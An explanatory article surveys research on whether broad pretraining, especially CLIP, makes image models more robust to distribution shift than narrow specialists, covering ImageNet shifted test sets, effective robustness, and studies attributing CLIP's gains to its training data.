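# Whether broad pretraining makes AI models less brittle than narrow specialists

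## What does it mean for a model to be brittle, and how is it measured?

Machine learning models usually do best on inputs that resemble their training data. A model is brittle if it works on such inputs but fails when they change. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) mentions software for detecting diabetic eye disease that did worse when health workers in Thailand used it in the field than it had in the laboratory where its makers tuned it. Since about 2019, many developers have started from a model already trained on very large and varied data instead of training a new one for each task. This broader training might be expected to make models less brittle, but whether it does depends a good deal on how brittleness is defined.

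Here, a narrow specialist is a model trained or tuned to do one task on one kind of data. Broad pretraining means training on large and varied data before, or instead of, training for a particular task. The result is usually called a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and defines it as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples include GPT-3, a language model, and CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million images and the text that appeared with them on the web. Pretraining typically uses a task that needs no human labelling, such as guessing a missing word. Developers can then adapt the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on data for a particular task. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because the model is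 unfinished and others build on it, and they warn that everything built on it inherits its flaws.

Breadth is a matter of degree. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, is narrow compared with CLIP but broad compared with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In the wild animal recognition experiments in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), the ImageNet models were the broadly pretrained ones. Whether an input is "out-of-distribution" also depends on the model. A pencil sketch lies outside the data of a model trained only on photographs, but perhaps well inside the data of a model trained on much of the web.

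### Four kinds of brittleness

The most common kind of brittleness is error under natural distribution shift, where the inputs change without anyone altering them to make the model fail. For example, each wildlife camera has its own angle, lighting and background, so a model trained on images from some cameras has to handle unfamiliar conditions when used on others. These errors often come from a spurious feature, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data without determining it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of sea turtles, which people mostly photograph in the sea, and tortoises, which they photograph on land. A classifier can score well on such photos by relying on the water, but it would then mistake a tortoise in a pond for a sea turtle.

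In tests of synthetic corruption, researchers use a program to degrade existing test images. They therefore know exactly what changed and by how much, which is rarely true of a natural shift. The standard collection, ImageNet-C, has 19 types of corruption at several levels of severity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) groups them into noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

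Adversarial inputs differ from both because someone chooses them to make the model fail. In image research, the attacker usually computes a tiny change to each pixel, tailored to the model. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that these changes must be finely tuned, and that models withstand random changes much better. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack, because the attacker searches for inputs the model gets wrong.

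The last kind concerns questions outside the model's knowledge, where the model should show low confidence or abstain, and a confident answer is a failure. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this called ImageNet-O, with 2,000 images of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. For instance, ImageNet has a class for triceratops but not for Tyrannosaurus rex, which appears in ImageNet-O. The test includes only images that a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, placed in one of its known classes with high confidence. The counterpart in language models is confabulation, called hallucination in benchmarks, in which a model gives a confident false answer to a question it lacks the knowledge to answer.

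### ImageNet and five shifted test sets

Most of the evidence on natural shift comes from ImageNet. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects, and a test set of 50,000 images. A model's ordinary accuracy is the share of those images that it labels correctly on its first guess. Researchers have built several other test sets with different pictures of all or some of the same classes, and five of these recur throughout the literature.

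ImageNetV2 differs least from the original test set. Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, drawing 10,000 new images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and having the same kind of paid online workers check the labels. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Their best explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When they chose the ten images in each class that the most workers had accepted, average accuracy was about 2 points above the original. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that corrects for selection bias and estimates the true drop at 3.6%. ImageNetV2 results therefore partly reflect how the images were selected, so small differences between models deserve some caution.

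The next two sets change the style of the picture. For ImageNet-Sketch, Wang and colleagues searched Google for black-and-white sketches of each class and cleaned the results by hand, which left 50,000 images, 50 per class. The sketches have no colour and little texture. AlexNet, an early neural network for images, classified 12% of them correctly. ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 of the classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and embroidery. The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings, so ImageNet's training data contains few images like these. Hendrycks and colleagues, who made the set, found that a ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those 200 classes to 63.9% on the renditions.

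*ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, tests models on photographs that depart from the usual ways people photograph objects. Workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with background, rotation and viewpoint set at random, so a chair might be lying on its side or a teapot might be on a bed. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes. On the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet, the tested models' accuracy dropped by 40 to 45%. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), argues that running the models on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the object itself affected the size of the drop, because it made the task harder for reasons that have little to do with pose. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), notes that a substantial drop remains even after accounting for problems with the labels.

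ImageNet-A needs separate handling because its images were selected for being misclassified by one model, a ResNet-50. In the 2019 paper that also introduced ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded large numbers of natural photographs and discarded every one that the ResNet-50 classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained, and after further filtering they picked 80 by hand. The final set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, and people classify about 90% of them correctly. The ResNet-50 scores close to zero because of how the images were selected, so it is a poor baseline. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 stay near chance on ImageNet-A, while above that "knee" each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A big gain on ImageNet-A may therefore be due more to the filter than to the new model.

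### The linear trend

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because models that are more accurate on one test set tend to do better on other test sets too. Recht and colleagues found that this relation was nearly linear across their models, with accuracy on ImageNetV2 close to 1.11 times the original ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and the best model at the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while the ranking of the models in between hardly changed. Taori and colleagues saw the same pattern on ObjectNet and other natural distribution shifts in a study of 204 ImageNet models.

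Miller and colleagues then trained more than 3,000 models, including both older methods such as nearest neighbours and modern networks, and tested them on several other pairs of datasets. A straight line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation between models on satellite images from later years, and more than 99% on ImageNetV2. Changing the model size, training time or number of training images moved models along the line but not off it. More data of the same kind therefore raises shifted accuracy only by the amount expected from the gain in ordinary accuracy. If varied data has a further benefit, broadly pretrained models should lie above the line.

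The linear trend is an empirical observation, and it sometimes fails. Miller and colleagues found that models with the same 95% accuracy on ordinary test data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on that task, to 95% on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation becomes nonlinear when the data contain spurious correlations. Using the trend as a baseline therefore requires first checking that it holds.

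Plots of the trend usually have both axes on a logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Accuracy must lie between 0 and 100%, but a straight line on ordinary axes can leave that range. Recht's formula, taken literally, gives a model with 18% accuracy a score slightly below zero on the new test. The logit scale avoids this because it extends without limit in both directions. On this scale, a step from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is also larger than a step from 50% to 55%. Some researchers instead use the probit, a similar transformation based on the bell curve.

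Recht and colleagues offer a toy model to explain why the result is a straight line. The model assumes that each image has a difficulty, that difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that each model has a single level of skill, s. If the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, then accuracy over the whole set is Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)). The probit is the inverse of Φ, so the probit of accuracy rises linearly with s. The same holds on a second test set with its own μ and σ, so plotting the probit accuracies on one set against those on the other also gives a straight line, which is lower if the second set is harder. They present this only as an illustration. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) supports this caution, since a line in two pieces on ordinary axes fits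 the ImageNetV2 data almost exactly as well.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues turned the trend into a measure. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the trend predicts for it:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

Here f is the model and β is the baseline, fitted to ordinary models with no extra training data or special treatment for robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives the baseline as β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where expit is the inverse of the logit and w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. Researchers test the baseline models on both test sets, convert the scores to logits, fit the line, and convert its predictions back into percentages. The result depends on which test set counts as "ordinary",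 which becomes important when models have different training data.

Suppose baseline models with 75% ordinary accuracy fall to 63% on a shifted test, while a new model with the same ordinary accuracy falls only to 69%. The new model's effective robustness is 69 − 63, or +6 points. These figures are realistic. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports drops on ImageNetV2 of about 12 points for most ImageNet models and 6 for CLIP.

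Two simpler alternatives to this measure, the raw drop in accuracy and the accuracy under shift, can rank the same two models differently. In the table below, models A and B come from an example by Taori and colleagues, C is the new model above, and D is invented. The baseline assumes a line of slope 1 through (75%, 63%), which is equivalent to multiplying every model's odds of being right by 0.57.

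| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Raw drop | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 69.4% | +5.6 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 | 83.6% | −7.6 |
| C | 75% | 69% | 6 | 63.0% | +6.0 |
| D | 95% | 90% | 5 | 91.5% | −1.5 |

B beats A on shifted accuracy but does worse on raw drop and effective robustness. D beats C on shifted accuracy and, narrowly, on raw drop, but C has much higher effective robustness. A clinic choosing between C and D should pick D, which is right far more often under either condition. Effective robustness is the better guide to whether a training method has improved a model beyond its ordinary accuracy.

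Real models show the same divergence. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. The adversarially trained model had a higher error rate on renditions, 68.6% compared with 63.9%. Its gap between ordinary photographs and renditions was nevertheless smaller, 43.5 points compared with 56.0, because its error rate on ordinary photographs had risen even more. For this reason, Taori and colleagues ask that a useful method also raise absolute accuracy under shift. Another measure is accuracy under shift as a fraction of ordinary accuracy. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) computed both this fraction and effective robustness over the five test sets and drew similar conclusions from each.

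Robustness to one kind of change does not generally carry over to another. Among models with special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to synthetic corruption and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to adversarial inputs, the correlation was −0.05. Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the broader conclusion that synthetic tests reveal little about robustness to real shifts. They showed that training on artificially distorted images cut a ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. When Taori and colleagues added models of this type to their collection, they confirmed the gain on renditions but found none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two findings are compatible because training on distorted images weakens a model's reliance on texture, which helps it recognize a painting of a chair but does little to help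 it recognize a chair lying on its side.

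## How large was CLIP's robustness gain, and what caused it?

In 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that CLIP lay far above the linear trend that ImageNet models had followed until then. According to Fang and colleagues, years of work on better training methods had produced no such gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The CLIP result started the argument over whether broad pretraining makes models less brittle, but it could not settle it, because CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways.

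### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. During training, the networks receive batches of images with their captions. They learn to make each image's vector point in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector, and away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. OpenAI trained the networks on the 400 million pairs for 32 passes.

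The measure of error is a contrastive loss. For image i in a batch of B pairs, with image vectors v and text vectors t, it is

L(i) = −ln [ exp(cos(v_i, t_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(v_i, t_j) / τ) ]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and j runs over all B captions. The learned temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. Suppose a batch has three captions, and the similarities divided by τ are 4 for the right one and 1 and 0 for the others. The right caption then gets a probability of 94%, and the loss is 0.07. If all three were equally similar, the probability would be 33% and the loss 1.10. A second loss does the same in the other direction, from each caption to the images, and training minimizes the average of the two.

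CLIP's training does not use ImageNet's list of classes. To use CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, someone writes each class name into a template such as "a photo of a lion" and runs the resulting phrases through the text network, which produces a vector for each class. CLIP then assigns an image to the class whose text vector is closest in direction to the image's vector. Crabbé and colleagues explain that these text vectors serve as the weights in an ordinary classifier's last layer. A specialist has to learn those weights from labelled examples.

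"Zero-shot" therefore means only that CLIP has not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, though it may have seen thousands of captioned images of lions. OpenAI's researchers also acknowledged that they had repeatedly checked scores on full validation sets while developing CLIP, which someone facing a new task could not do.

### The 2021 comparison

The researchers compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of the ResNet-50, that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

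| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

The two models have the same ordinary accuracy, so the trend predicts the same shifted accuracy for both. This makes the last column roughly the difference in their effective robustness. It is approximate for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet because these cover fewer classes, and the models may not be equally accurate on ordinary photographs of those classes. The smaller number of classes also explains how CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R's renditions than on ImageNet as a whole.

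The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, deserves the least weight. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is similar enough to fail on most of them too. The differences on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet do not have this problem and are still very large. Across seven natural shifts (these five and two made from video frames), zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets.

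OpenAI's researchers hypothesized that CLIP was more robust because it had never trained on ImageNet, and so could not pick up cues that work only there. It could still rely on spurious features that its web data shared with the test sets. Consistent with the hypothesis, most of the advantage disappeared when they fitted a classifier to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's labels. But they did not consider the question settled, and named the large, varied training data and the use of language as other possible causes.

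### Testing the candidate causes

Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the distribution those images came from, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. OpenAI had already found that the size and design of the network made no difference to robustness. Outsiders could not retrain CLIP with one factor changed because OpenAI has not released its 400 million training pairs, so the team ran smaller experiments that varied the factors separately.

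To isolate the effect of language, they needed images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet came with only labels, but many of its photographs were from Flickr, and an old release of the dataset listed every image's web address. The team used these addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, more than a third of ImageNet's training set. One photograph in the "payphone" class is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The class name appears somewhere in the text for 94% of the images.

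They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on the pictures and their text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the pictures and their labels. If language caused the robustness, the CLIP model should have had higher shifted accuracy than a classifier with the same ordinary accuracy. This classifier was much more accurate on ImageNet, at 48.7% compared with 31.5% for the CLIP model, but the team had also trained classifiers on random subsets of the data, and two of these allow a fair comparison.

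| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| CLIP, all images with text | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

CLIP falls between the two classifiers on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, below both on sketches, and one to three points above both on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet difference might be a benefit of language, but it is much smaller than the 40 points in OpenAI's comparison.

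Fang and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's text network had learned something important from the 400 million captions. They took OpenAI's trained text network and trained a new image network to match it on ImageNet-Captions. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to as much as 38.3%, but the model stayed on the same trend. Crabbé and colleagues later compared CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions with 16 CLIP image networks trained on six larger web datasets. The ImageNet-Captions models had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted sets.

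In the next experiment, Fang and colleagues did the reverse, keeping varied web images and removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this set show effective robustness. The researchers started from a network trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method in which the network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the 1.7 million images whose text matched exactly one class, discarded the text, and fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier.

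This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy. The first model's labels also came from captions, but a simple text search was enough to extract them. On this account, language helps indirectly, because captions let developers use a great variety of images without paying people to label them.

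Prompts were easier to test because changing them requires no retraining. In more than a hundred trials, the team varied the templates, the class names and the number of synonyms, and surrounded the class names with random words. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

One weakness of this measure is that a model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Suppose a model scores 75% on ordinary images and 63% on shifted ones, exactly as the baseline in the earlier worked example predicts. If it guessed at random half the time, its scores would fall to about 37.5% and 31.5%. For a model that scores 37.5% on ordinary images, the baseline predicts only 25.4% on shifted ones, so the model would gain about 6 points of effective robustness.

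To test whether the contrastive loss explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues evaluated several image-only models trained on ImageNet with contrastive methods, including SimCLR's successor. These had little or no effective robustness. Models trained on ImageNet to fill in hidden parts of an image were somewhat more robust, but still far less robust than CLIP. The researchers did not establish what caused this small improvement, so the training method may have a modest effect of its own.

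### Why more of the same data does not help

The remaining possible causes were the number of training images and their distribution. More data of the same kind only moves ordinary classifiers along the trend line, and the same seems to be true of CLIP. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites the developers of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, who found that models trained on 15 million image-text pairs or fewer follow the same effective robustness trend as OpenAI's models trained on 400 million.

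Nguyen and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Suppose there are two classes, and each input is a point in a space with d dimensions. In any dataset, the two classes lie on opposite sides along some direction, with random noise added. Let θ be that direction in the training data, θ₁ in the ordinary test and θ₂ in the shifted test. A classifier trained on n examples learns θ plus an error that shrinks as n grows. When n and d are both large, its accuracy on test k approaches

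acc_k = Φ( cos(θ_k, θ) · ρ_k · c )

where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve, ρ_k measures how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in test k, and c collects everything about the amount of data, its noise and the training method. The probit undoes Φ. Dividing the probit of the shifted accuracy by the probit of the ordinary accuracy gives the slope of the trend line:

slope = cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / ( cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁ )

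c has cancelled out. More data of the same kind increases c, which raises both accuracies and moves the model up the line. Only a different kind of training data, which changes θ, can change the line itself. Similarly, a million more photographs of sea turtles in the sea would teach a model to recognize such photographs very reliably, but water would still be a good cue in all of them.

Real networks are not linear classifiers, so this explains how the pattern could arise but does not prove that it must. It agrees with the experiments and supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

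### Which data, and does mixing help?

Fang and colleagues' experiments show that the images a model learns from affect its robustness, but they don't establish whether diversity is the cause. The paper describes the distribution that helps as "more diverse", but the experiments compared only two training distributions and did not vary diversity by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources: Flickr (through YFCC), Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from across the web, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million image-text pairs. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock did best on sketches, Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, and the two web collections and Shutterstock were well ahead on renditions. On ImageNetV2, all six followed the same line. Wikipedia, though carefully curated,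 did not necessarily beat sources with hardly any filtering.

A training source seems to help most with shifts towards the kind of image it already contains. Shutterstock has many drawings and vector illustrations, while the Reddit collection comes from forums chosen for having mostly photographs. A sketch may therefore not be very new to a model trained on the web.

Combining data sources did not give a model the strengths of each. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION lay between the trends of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same trend, and changing the proportions moved the trend smoothly from one source's line to the other's. An equal mixture of all six sources was less robust on each shift than the best single source for that shift. Averaging the outputs of separately trained models gave the same in-between trend, so developers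 can predict with little compute how a mixture will perform before they train on it.

The mathematical model also accounts for this. Mixing two datasets averages their directions, so the numerator and denominator of the slope formula each become an average. Suppose the two tests are equally noisy. If one dataset's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the ordinary test and 0.4 with the shifted test, its slope is 0.5. If another's has cosines of 0.5 and 0.45, its slope is 0.9. An equal mixture of the two, with directions of equal length, has a slope of (0.4 + 0.45) / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.65.

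Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers should test each source separately and take more data from the better ones, instead of sampling at random from all of them. This is good advice when the developer knows which shift to expect. When the developer doesn't, a mixture has the advantage of doing better than the worst source on every shift. Their experiments were also small by the standards of large foundation models, and the argument that the findings hold at greater scale depends on the trend lines staying the same.

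### Was there a gain in effective robustness at all?

Shi and colleagues objected to using ImageNet as the ordinary test for every model. ImageNet images are somewhat unfamiliar to a CLIP model trained only on YFCC, so its ImageNet score understates how well it handles images like its training data. The trend then predicts too low a score for it under shift. When the team used held-out YFCC images as the ordinary test instead, the comparison on ImageNetV2 reversed, and the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust.

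Their remedy was to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests together, which means fitting a plane where earlier work fitted a line:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on images from the other training source. Averaged over four shifted sets, effective robustness fell from 2.59 points to 0.77 for models trained on YFCC, and from 5.96 points to zero for models trained on LAION. The plane also fitted much better. For ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation among the models in the LAION comparison, and the two accuracies together explained 98%.

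CLIP's scores on sketches and ObjectNet are unchanged by the reanalysis, and a LAION model still recognizes many more sketches than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. But the reanalysis contradicts the idea that CLIP's training method adds robustness beyond what its data would predict, which fits the findings of Fang and colleagues. The method can't be applied to OpenAI's original CLIP because it requires a test set drawn from each model's training data. Some LAION models that the team downloaded, and had not used to fit the plane, also kept an unexplained 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

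OpenAI's researchers had reached a similar view of their own model. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is worse than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels. The researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalization and instead relies on training data so varied that most inputs will be familiar.

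### Could a specialist share the gain?

If the benefit comes from the data, a narrow specialist should be able to get it too. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier to recognize 100 ImageNet classes, using 2.4 million images from ImageNet, YFCC, LAION and the labelled collection OpenImages. Its accuracy on shifted images was comparable to that of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million pairs, about 170 times as many. They also trained caption-based and label-based models on the same data. The two did about equally well on small amounts of data, but the label-based models were more robust on larger amounts.

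This is compatible with the finding that mixing sources dilutes robustness, because a mixture can be less robust than its best source and still much more robust than ImageNet alone. In addition, Feuer and colleagues measured plain accuracy under shift rather than effective robustness, and more data does improve plain accuracy.

The specialist had an advantage over CLIP because all its images came from a search for the 100 classes in the test, whereas CLIP's data was collected for general use. A developer can copy this approach only where varied images of the relevant classes exist. Feuer and colleagues mention a medical imaging dataset, PCam, that has only about 320,000 images, and few medical images come with informative captions. In such fields, a foundation model may be the only practical way to benefit from varied data, even if a specialist could in principle do as well.

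CLIP's training method does matter for one kind of robustness, which is robustness to class imbalance. Web data contain far more pictures of some classes than of others, and ordinary classifiers tend to neglect the rare ones. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends less on how common the class is, and that more descriptive captions reduce the dependence further. Part of the reason is that CLIP only has to tell apart the captions in the current batch, so a rare class does not compete with every common class at every step. Ordinary classifiers can benefit from the same approach. When Wen and colleagues trained one to choose among a random subset of the classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions.

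## Do broad models generalise to new domains, or have they already seen them?

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images, which could help in two ways. Varied pictures of dogs might teach a model to recognize dogs even in styles it has never seen, which would be extrapolation. Or the training data might already include the styles used in the test, which would be coverage. Either could produce a high score on ImageNet-Sketch, but only extrapolation gives much reason to expect good results on kinds of images missing from the training data.

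### Duplicated images and familiar styles

The most obvious way a test loses its value is that copies of its images end up in the training data. This is hard to detect from outside. For *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained open vision-language models on popular benchmarks. Existing detection methods either missed the contamination or gave inconsistent results.

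A training set with no images from ImageNet-Sketch may still contain millions of other sketches, so removing copies of the test images doesn't make sketches new to the model. This is called domain contamination, where a domain is a group of images with a common style, such as photographs or paintings.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, compared with 35% of those with no close match. That difference may overstate the effect of duplication, because images that people copy online may also be easier to recognize.

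The team measured the effect directly by retraining CLIP without the close matches. They defined the similarity of two images as the cosine between the vectors an existing CLIP model gives them. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. The test images were then no closer to the remaining LAION data than to ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million of about 201 million images.

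Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, and the same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The change was negligible on the other tests. The model that scored 44.8% on sketches scored 68.3% on ImageNet, and the trend for ImageNet models with that accuracy predicts only about 14% on sketches. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

If the test had a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted very similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left sketches of cats and chairs. The experiment therefore did not test whether CLIP could work well without any sketches, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out. They did not try to remove the whole domain because that would have required a nearly perfect classifier of styles, and because the domain's boundaries are unclear. For example, it is hard to say whether a photograph of a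 tattooed arm counts as a drawing.

### Removing the renditions

A year later, much the same group built that classifier. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 images from existing tests as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based on texture. Images that keep fine texture, such as photographs, counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. Collages and images that were mostly text counted as ambiguous.

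They used 13,000 of the LAION labels to train classifiers, and set the thresholds so that, on a validation set, 98% of the images accepted into each group belonged there. Because the thresholds were so strict, the classifier for natural images found fewer than half of them, and the rest went unused. The team obtained LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions, from a deduplicated LAION of about 200 million images.

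The classifiers also showed that at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. The share was still at least 6.4% in the 2023 experiment's training data, after close matches to all the tests had been removed. Some of the tests also contained images from the wrong domain (at least 5% of ImageNet-R, for instance), so the team made cleaned versions of them.

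They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images, changing only which images were in the training set. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
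| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.7 points. This is the clearest evidence that CLIP's success on drawings and paintings depends on having trained on them.

A model might still learn to recognize drawings if it were trained on enough photographs. To test this, the researchers trained pairs of models on datasets of five sizes, from 4 million to 57 million images. One model in each pair learned only from photographs and the other from a random LAION sample of the same size. They divided the photograph-only model's accuracy by the other model's. A ratio of 1 would mean that training without renditions had not reduced accuracy.

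On photographs the ratio was about 1 or slightly higher, and on most of the rendition tests it was about 0.4. (The averages in the table give 17.8 / 39.6, or 0.45.) If the photograph-only models were learning to extrapolate with more data, the ratio should have risen towards 1, but it hardly changed over a 14-fold increase in training set size. More photographs did improve accuracy on renditions, but only in proportion to the improvement from more ordinary web data.

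The photograph-only model did extrapolate to some extent, since guessing would have scored below 1% on these tests. In another experiment, the team added renditions to photograph collections of different sizes. Models trained on the larger collections needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But a small number of renditions improved recognition of renditions more than a much larger number of photographs did.

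The study tested only one CLIP design and size, ViT-B/32, and only one pair of domains, photographs and renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for other designs and larger datasets, because earlier work found that neither has much effect on the trend lines. This is reasonable, but OpenAI's 400 million pairs were already seven times their largest training set. About 5% of the held-out LAION images that the classifier accepted as natural were not, so LAION-Natural probably still contained a few renditions, and a perfectly clean set might have given a score even lower than 17.8%.

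The findings also do not account for all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Close matches do not seem to explain this robustness either. The 2023 study found that LAION and ImageNet were about equally similar to these three tests, and that deleting the closest matches to ObjectNet changed accuracy on it by only 0.3 points. Web photographs may well cover unusual angles and backgrounds that the similarity measure misses, but nobody has yet removed such photographs to test this.

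### What remains after accounting for the training data

Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their reanalysis, which added a sample of the web data as a second reference test. Besides small models they trained themselves, they examined OpenCLIP models trained on LAION. The OpenCLIP models' average effective robustness over four shifted tests was 22.6 points with ImageNet as the only reference, but 1.3 points with both references.

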